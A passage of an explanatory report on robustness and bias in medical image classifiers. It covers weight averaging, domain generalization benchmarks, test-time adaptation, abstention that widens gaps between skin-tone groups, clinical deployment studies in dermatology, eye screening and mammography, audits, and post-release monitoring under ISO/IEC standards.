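| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
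| Whole network, weights averaged | 86.8% | 89.4% | 71.1% | 76.9% |

The averaged model did better than both of the two models it was made from on ImageNet and on the changed test sets. It is no slower to run, because it is a single network.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a model that is no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and ends fairly close to them. The explanation is clearer when developers fine-tune only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model gives more decisive scores on familiar pictures and the original model does so on most unfamiliar ones. When the two disagree, the average therefore tends to follow the model that is more reliable on that kind of picture.

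The method also reduces the risk that a developer who compares models by ImageNet score will choose one that does worse under changed conditions. Two fine-tuned versions that differed only in learning rate had ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracy under changed conditions differed by as much as 8 points.

Averaging also beat ordinary fine-tuning on specialised images, by 3.5 points on satellite images from later years and by 6.2 points on images from wildlife cameras in new places. It requires an original model that can already attempt the task, but many pre-trained networks have no last layer for it. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) handles this by first fitting only a last layer, then fine-tuning the whole network and averaging the two versions.

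The idea has since spread beyond images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of a language model to combine the early version's variety of answers with the late version's accuracy.

### Methods designed for places the model has not seen

Researchers have also designed training methods for domain generalization, which means making a classifier work in places it wasn't trained on. Developers label each training image with its source, such as a hospital, and the method favours features that stay the same across sources. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between sources in the average and spread of the network's features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features that would need a different last layer for each source.

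Each method assumes that something stays the same, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose 10% of the lesions at one clinic are malignant and 30% at another, which takes urgent referrals. A perfect feature that equals 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise would average 0.1 at the first clinic and 0.3 at the second. CORAL would penalise the network for that difference, even though it reflects a real difference in cancer rates.

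Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one source at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Every method got 20 random combinations of settings, and the researchers repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. These are some of the averages:

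| Method | Accuracy on the hidden source |
|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 67.1% |
| Ordinary training | 67.0% |
| IRM | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules the researchers used to choose settings. On four of the datasets, their ordinary training also beat the best earlier results they had found. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which suggests that some earlier papers had compared new methods with weak baselines.

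*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds do not reproduce its published figures, because they generate different settings. This makes the exact figures harder to check. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether some of the tasks are realistic, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons could collect some.

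Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, answered that objection with datasets in which the changes were real. Their results agree with DomainBed's. The table gives the four datasets that involve classifying images:

| Images and measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
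| Wildlife photographs, new cameras (macro-averaged F1) | 47.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Satellite images, later years (accuracy in the worst region) | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches (accuracy) | 39.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |

The first two columns of figures are for ordinary training, and the last three are for the special methods under new conditions. Only CORAL on the wildlife photographs beat ordinary training, by less than two points. Results for the tissue slides varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the differences between methods on those slides are unreliable.

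As with the re-collected ImageNet pictures, the new images might simply be harder. For the satellite and cell images, Koh and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the test images the same and replacing some of the training images with ones from the new conditions. For the satellite images, the replacement raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, while none of the special methods raised it. If the makers of the lesion classifier can get labelled images from a new clinic, buying those is probably a better use of their money than a more elaborate training method.

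The satellite image results also show a connection between robustness and bias. When the researchers tested on images from the same years as the training data, accuracy was similar across regions of the world, but on images from later years it differed widely between regions. A fairness test that used only images from the training years would have missed this gap.

### Adapting to a new clinic's images

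A new clinic can usually supply many photographs long before it has diagnoses for them. Test-time adaptation uses these unlabelled images to adjust the model after release. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this kind of adaptation promising, but it can fail badly.

The simplest version changes only how the network scales its features. Many networks subtract a feature's average over the training images and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose the average was 5 and the standard deviation was 2, and the new clinic's camera adds 3 to every value. A value that should have been 6 becomes 9, and the network scales it to (9 − 5) / 2 = 2 instead of (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. Recalculating the average from the clinic's images gives 8, so the network scales the value to (9 − 8) / 2 = 0.5, which is correct.

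This correction assumes that only the camera has changed. If the average rose because the clinic treats more people with cancer, the correction would remove part of the signal. Small batches make this worse, since ten photographs from one morning may all be of similar patients.

A stronger version also changes some of the weights, usually to lower the entropy of the model's predictions on the new images. This is meant to make the model confident in the right answers, but it pushes each prediction towards whichever class it already favours. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5 and the new camera lowers a cancer's score from 0.62 to 0.42, so the model misses the cancer. Adaptation might then push the score down to 0.05, which reduces entropy from 0.98 to 0.29 but makes the model more confident in its mistake.

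In the worst case, the model collapses and gives every image the same label. A lesion classifier that is certain every lesion is benign has zero entropy, so it meets the goal of adaptation perfectly. The danger is greater when one label is much more common than the others, because most of the adjustments push in the same direction. The collapsed model would also count as highly robust under the entropy measure in the 24029-3 draft.

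Developers can reduce the risk by changing only a few weights, skipping images on which the model is unsure, or regularly returning to the original weights. Another safeguard, rewarding the model for using all the labels equally, would backfire in a clinic where 90% of lesions are benign. For networks that keep learning in use, the ISO/IEC draft requires developers to assess each updated version on the new data and the old. A clinic whose model adapted every day would therefore need to test it each time on a fixed set of diagnosed images and compare its accuracy across skin-tone groups.

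### Handing unfamiliar images to a person

If the system can detect unfamiliar images and pass them to an operator, the classifier does not have to cope with every image. In that case, the ISO/IEC draft allows the robustness assessment to focus on whether the detection works.

Low confidence is the easiest warning sign to use, but Ovadia and colleagues showed that networks can be very confident about images unlike any they trained on. Another approach flags an image if its features are too far from those of the training images.

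Suppose 200 of a clinic's 10,000 photographs come from patients' phones, which are outside the domain. A detector flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800. The dermatologist then receives 180 phone photographs and 490 ordinary ones, so only 27% of the flagged images are from outside the domain. The other 20 phone photographs still reach the classifier.

False flags may also be more common for darker skin. Four fifths of the training images show lighter skin, so the detector may be more likely to flag ordinary pictures of darker skin as unfamiliar. If it wrongly flags 3% of ordinary pictures of lighter skin and 13% of those of darker skin, the overall false-flag rate is still 5%.

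A detector that checks images one at a time will also miss a change in the mix of patients, because each image may look ordinary on its own.

### When abstention widens the gap

A system can also abstain on images inside its domain when the model is unsure. Researchers call this selective classification. Suppose the makers hand the 10% of test images with the least confident predictions to a dermatologist. The effect depends on whose images those are. Here are two possible outcomes:

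| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No abstention** | | | |
| Error rate | 10% | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| **Mostly lighter-skin images handed over** | | | |
| Images handed over | 900 of 8,000 | 100 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Error rate on the rest | 6.5% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Sensitivity on the rest | 94.6% | 74.7% | 90.5% |
| **Mostly darker-skin images handed over** | | | |
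| Images handed over | 300 of 8,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Error rate on the rest | 9.7% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Sensitivity on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first outcome, abstention lowers the overall error rate by more than a quarter, but nearly all the benefit goes to patients with lighter skin. The model's mistakes on darker skin are mostly high-confidence ones, which abstention does not catch, so the gap in sensitivity between the two groups grows from 15 percentage points to 20.

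Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. They studied three image and two text datasets on which networks tend to learn shortcuts, and gradually raised the confidence a model needed before it could answer. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but on CelebA, accuracy for the worst group fell.

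This can happen when a model is wrong about a group more often than it is right. Take 100 images from such a group:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 15 | 30 |
| Unsure | 25 | 30 |

The model classifies 40 of the 100 correctly. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it classifies 15 of the remaining 45 correctly, and accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises accuracy in a group if the model is right at least half the time in that group and lowers it otherwise.

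Groups with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind. On one of the text datasets, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues compared the real systems with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignored groups when choosing where to abstain. The real systems did worse than the hypothetical one on the worst group.

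In one of the image datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on tubes and other devices. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device. These patients matter most, because they may not yet have a diagnosis or treatment. Letting classifiers abstain more often sometimes raised accuracy for the worst group and sometimes lowered it.

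To fix this, Jones and colleagues reduced the gap between groups by training the networks with group DRO before adding abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group.

In the second outcome of the lesion example, sensitivity is 90% in both groups on the images the model still classifies, so the makers could report that they had closed the gap. But 35% of patients with darker skin have to wait for a dermatologist, compared with about 4% of patients with lighter skin. Jones and colleagues left the downsides of abstention and its uneven use across groups to later work.

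The result for patients also depends on the dermatologist. The images handed over include 30 cancers on lighter skin and 80 on darker skin. If the dermatologist finds 80% of those on lighter skin and 60% of those on darker skin, the clinic as a whole finds 89.6% and 78% of the cancers in each group, respectively. The figure for darker skin is below the makers' 80% minimum, although the model appears to pass. The makers should apply their acceptance criteria to the model and the dermatologist together, and limit how much the share of images handed over can differ between groups.

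## Test with users and monitor in use

A dermatologist who reviews the model's output can widen or narrow the gap between groups, so the makers of the lesion classifier need to test the model and the dermatologist together. ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires tests of the whole system as well as the model, because people can introduce bias when they prepare data, design a screen or act on a result. Where appropriate, the organisation must also test with users to find out whether the interface reinforces bias. One risk is automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated suggestion and ignore correct information from other sources.

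"Where appropriate" leaves a lot to the organisation, and testing with realistic users in realistic conditions is only a recommendation. The final draft suggests several approaches. For the lesion classifier, each has a different weakness:

| Approach | What the makers could do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Run the complete system in a clinic, from photograph to referral | A short test will include few cancers |
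| Independent audit | Have outside experts check it against discrimination law or TS 12791 | A system can conform and still do badly if its thresholds are lax |
| Structured experiment | Compare doctors' diagnoses with and without the model | Doctors may decide differently when no patient depends on them |
| Bug bounty | Pay outsiders who find biased results | Outsiders without diagnosed images cannot recognise a missed cancer |

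The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a research and advocacy group, has published a report on adapting bug bounties, which come from computer security, to harms caused by algorithms. The group also warns that algorithm audits have become more popular but "remain poorly defined". A buyer who receives an audit report should therefore check which version of the system the auditor tested, on whose images and against which thresholds.

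### Doctors with and without help

A model that is equally accurate for every group can still widen the gap in doctors' diagnoses. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. They used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, spread almost evenly across skin types. For each photograph, the doctor:

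1. typed up to three possible diagnoses
2. saw a model's suggestion, if it was different
3. ignored the suggestion, added it to the list or made it the leading diagnosis
4. saw the correct answer.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two models. One was a real network that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy on all skin types. The other imitated a better future system. The researchers made it by correcting many of the network's wrong answers, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

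Even the weaker model helped a lot. These are the shares of leading diagnoses that were correct for the eight main diseases:

| | Without help | With the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% |
| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% |

(The figures are low because doctors had a single photograph, no patient history and no list of answers to choose from.)

Before they saw any suggestion, the doctors as a whole were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The weaker model's suggestions improved primary-care doctors' accuracy on both, but by less on dark skin, which widened the gap by five points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin, but the experiment did not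 test this explanation.

Doctors also made the model's suggestion their leading diagnosis 9 percentage points less often when the button for doing so was at the bottom instead of the top. Accuracy of the leading diagnosis was then 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care doctors, so the button's position had about as large an effect as the weaker model's help.

Automation bias was rare. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But they saw the correct answer after every photograph, so they could learn how much to trust the model. A doctor in a clinic may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the correct diagnosis. The experiment also used mainly inflammatory-looking diseases, not moles, so the makers of the lesion classifier would need to run their own experiment.

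### An eye-disease classifier in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away to be read, which takes up to ten weeks. Google built a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and can return a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 clinics.

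According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to classify reliably, partly because nurses often worked in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

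The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists would first review rejected pictures alongside the patient's records. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The rule about rejected pictures had caused these harms, and testing the classifier on good photographs would not have revealed them.

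The same rule could harm one group more than another. Suppose the lesion classifier rejects 2% of photographs of lighter skin and 8% of photographs of darker skin because of blur or glare. At the clinic with 5,000 patients in each group, it would reject 100 photographs of lighter skin, including about 10 cancers, and 400 of darker skin, including about 40. If three in ten of the patients with rejected photographs never attended the second appointment, about 3 cancers on lighter skin and 12 on darker skin would go undetected. Measured sensitivity would not change, because the model never classified those lesions.

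The person taking the photographs can also affect how many are usable. In a study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary-care clinics were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, and a trained photographer took them in the specialty clinics. The clinics may have differed in other ways, but training staff is still a cheap remedy to try before retraining a network.

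*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial in clinics in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020, in which a deep learning system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the trial does not show what would happen without them. The trial referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease and ungradable images.

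### Recent studies of breast screening

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) normally has two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles difficult cases. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) summarises two studies of a Google classifier that could replace the second reader. The first study used stored mammograms from 115,973 women. With the classifier, the cancer detection rate was 9.33 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader.

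The researchers also compared the classifier with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and deprivation. For each group, they wanted to rule out the possibility that the classifier's sensitivity was more than 5 points lower. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, two groups did not pass:

| Group | Women | Classifier's sensitivity minus reader's | 95% interval |
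|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived tenth | 2,192 | +7.0 points | −10.3 to +24.4 |
| Mixed ethnicity | 1,132 | −4.8 points | −16.0 to 0.0 |

The classifier did better than the reader in the most deprived group but still failed, because the group had too few cancers to rule out a large deficit. In the other group, one extra missed cancer out of 21 would produce a difference of 4.8 points. The study found no notable differences between groups overall, which is reassuring for the large groups but is weak evidence about these two.

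The second study had the same problem with even smaller numbers. In it, 22 mammogram readers settled difficult cases with either a second person's opinion or the classifier's. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. For one make of X-ray machine, there were only 35 cancers, and sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the classifier, a difference of two cancers.

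Better classification did not always lead to better decisions. The panels overruled the classifier on 93 cancers it had correctly flagged, most of which were hard to see. Overall, sensitivity and specificity with the classifier were no worse than with two human readers, and using the classifier would reduce the number of readings the NHS needs by an estimated 46%.

*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant differences by age, race, ethnicity or breast density, but included only 202 patients. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used 306,839 mammograms, enough to study smaller groups, though several of the researchers worked for a company that develops such software.

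All these comparisons between groups used past mammograms. The first NHS study also ran the classifier live at 12 sites, but the classifier's results did not affect anyone's care. The studies therefore cannot show whether using a classifier reduces late diagnoses in any group.

### What happened after a public audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their *Gender Shades* results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, about two months before publishing them with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whom each product misclassified:

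| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months. The new versions narrowed the gap without becoming less accurate for lighter-skinned men.

The audit may well deserve much of the credit for these improvements, but nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers had chosen the first three companies partly for their market share, and those companies may already have been planning updates. They could also have tuned their products to this test, because the published paper explained how to rebuild the collection of portraits. Raji and Buolamwini's results show that companies can reduce such errors quickly,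 but not how much they would have reduced them without the publicity.

IBM's own test shows why an outside audit is useful. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the portraits, compared with 17.0% in the outside test, but it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will get an error rate closer to 17.0%.

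### Monitoring step by step

Both international documents extend testing beyond release. For the lesion classifier, their main steps would be:

1. **Log the results.** TS 12791 requires enough logging to monitor whether the measures against bias still work. The makers could record each lesion's score, the threshold, the software version, the camera, the patient's skin-tone group and whether the doctor followed the result.
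2. **Collect recent images.** ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 requires a regular sample that represents how clinics actually use the system. The organisation chooses the frequency according to the risk.
3. **Obtain reliable diagnoses.** The sample needs to include lesions that the model cleared as well as those it flagged.
4. **Repeat the original tests.** The draft requires the same thresholds as before release.
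5. **Decide whether to re-evaluate.** TS 12791 requires written criteria for when to repeat all the verification work.

Keeping the original thresholds prevents a slow decline from going unnoticed. Suppose sensitivity on darker skin falls by 2 points every six months, from 88% to 78% over two and a half years. Each fall would be within a 5-point limit if the makers compared each result only with the previous one, but the last result would fail the original 80% minimum.

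TS 12791 lists changes that can require a new assessment, including a new setting, different patients, a new use and a change in how images relate to diagnoses. It also recommends considering changes to the user interface, which seems wise after the button experiment, even if the network is unchanged. A full re-evaluation under the 24029-3 draft repeats the original validation and documents how the network and its domain have changed.

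TS 12791 covers bias, but monitoring it during operation is only one of several measures that an organisation "should" consider. The robustness draft makes regular testing compulsory but does not require separate results for each skin-tone group. A company's monitoring plan should therefore also include repeating the group comparisons.

Monitoring needs group labels on new images, but Article 4a of the EU AI Act requires providers to delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. TS 12791 recommends keeping appropriate documentation and data even after a system is retired, so that people can investigate past incidents. Providers could keep counts for each group and delete the individual labels, but investigators could not then recheck those labels.

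### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the makers release the version of the lesion classifier that uses a lower threshold for darker skin, where it has 88% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A new camera then lowers sensitivity on darker skin to 78%. If 20% of the cancers are on darker skin, overall sensitivity falls by only 2 points, so the makers need to monitor results on darker skin separately.

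They want an 80% chance of noticing the fall and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The clinic sees 2,500 patients a year, of whom 500 have darker skin, and 50 of those have cancer:

| Assumption | Cancers needed on darker skin | Time at one clinic | Time at five similar clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 88% is exact | About 80 | 19 months | 4 months |
| The original 88% is an estimate from 200 cancers | About 160 | 38 months | 8 months |

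Even on the more favourable assumption, the single clinic would miss about eight extra cancers before it had enough cases. If 1% of patients had cancer instead of 10%, the wait would be ten times as long. Pooling data from five clinics shortens the wait, but only if all five have the same problem. A faulty camera at only one clinic would lower the pooled figure by just 2 points.

The calculation also depends on someone finding the cancers the model misses. With 80 cancers and 78% sensitivity, the model flags about 62 and misses about 18. If the clinic biopsies only flagged lesions, it will record about 62 cancers and no misses, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

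A dermatologist could examine a random quarter of the cleared lesions and multiply the number of missed cancers found by four to estimate the total. The sample would contain four or five of the 18 missed cancers on average, but chance could put the estimated sensitivity anywhere between about 65% and 95%. The alternative is to wait for missed cancers to appear later, as the NHS studies did with 39 months of follow-up.

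Biopsy records may also be less complete for darker skin. Groh and colleagues found that dermatologists and primary-care doctors recommended biopsies for a potentially fatal skin lymphoma less often when it appeared on dark skin. A clinic that relied on its usual biopsies to check the model could therefore find fewer of the cases the model missed in the group it most needs to monitor.

### Alarms that need no diagnoses

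Because diagnoses arrive slowly, developers often also use shift detectors, which look for changes in the images or the model's outputs. Some common kinds are:

| What the detector measures | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, sharpness and similar properties | A new camera that the model handles well | A fault in a property nobody measures |
| Whether a second network can tell new images from old | Almost any new clinic | A change in which lesions are malignant |
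| The share of lesions flagged | A change in how many patients have cancer | Extra missed cancers offset by extra false alarms |
| The model's average confidence | Unusual pictures that it still classifies correctly | Confident mistakes |

With enough images, detectors can respond to trivial changes. If brightness typically varies by 30 levels between photographs, a one-level change in the average is statistically significant with 10,000 photographs, though it probably has no effect on diagnosis. The second-network method has the same weakness, since the networks in the pneumonia study could identify which hospital more than 99.9% of X-rays came from. Measuring many properties also produces more false alarms by chance, just as comparing many groups does.

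Detectors can also miss serious changes. If the new camera lowers sensitivity on darker skin by 10 points but leaves specificity unchanged, the share of darker-skin lesions flagged falls from 26.8% to 25.8%. To notice this reliably, the makers would need about 12,000 images from that group, which would take the clinic 24 years to collect. A fall in the cancer rate from 10% to 8.5% would cause the same drop in the share flagged.

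Monitoring all patients together makes it even harder to detect a problem in a small group. If a fault affects only patients with darker skin, and they make up a fifth of all patients, the overall average changes by only a fifth as much as the group's own average. Detecting that smaller change would take about 25 times as many images as testing the group separately. Since one image in five comes from the group, the overall test would take about five times as long as the separate one.

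Shift detectors are still useful if an alarm leads someone to collect diagnoses and find out what changed. In the live phase of the first NHS study, the researchers monitored how often the classifier recommended recalling a woman for further tests. Xi and Golden report that this phase exposed a shift between older training data and current mammograms, and that the researchers adjusted the decision thresholds during the study. But adjusting a threshold to restore the old recall rate would be a mistake if the rate had changed because more women had cancer.

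### Whether following a standard makes a difference

None of these studies tests whether following a standard reduces bias or improves robustness. They compare doctors with and without a model, observe clinics or test products, but do not compare developers who follow TS 12791 with developers who don't. The case for the standard therefore depends on evidence about individual steps, such as testing groups separately, and that evidence does not show how well companies carry out those steps.

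A simple comparison between companies that adopt a voluntary standard and those that don't would not show whether the standard reduces gaps. Careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it, and their products might have had smaller gaps anyway. Adoption can also mean very different things, because each company sets its own pass marks.

A better study would test products from companies that adopt the standard and companies that don't, before and after adoption, using diagnosed images that none of the developers had seen. Raji and Buolamwini had no such earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos. A health service could go further by introducing the standard for its suppliers in stages, in random order, and comparing missed cancers between the groups.
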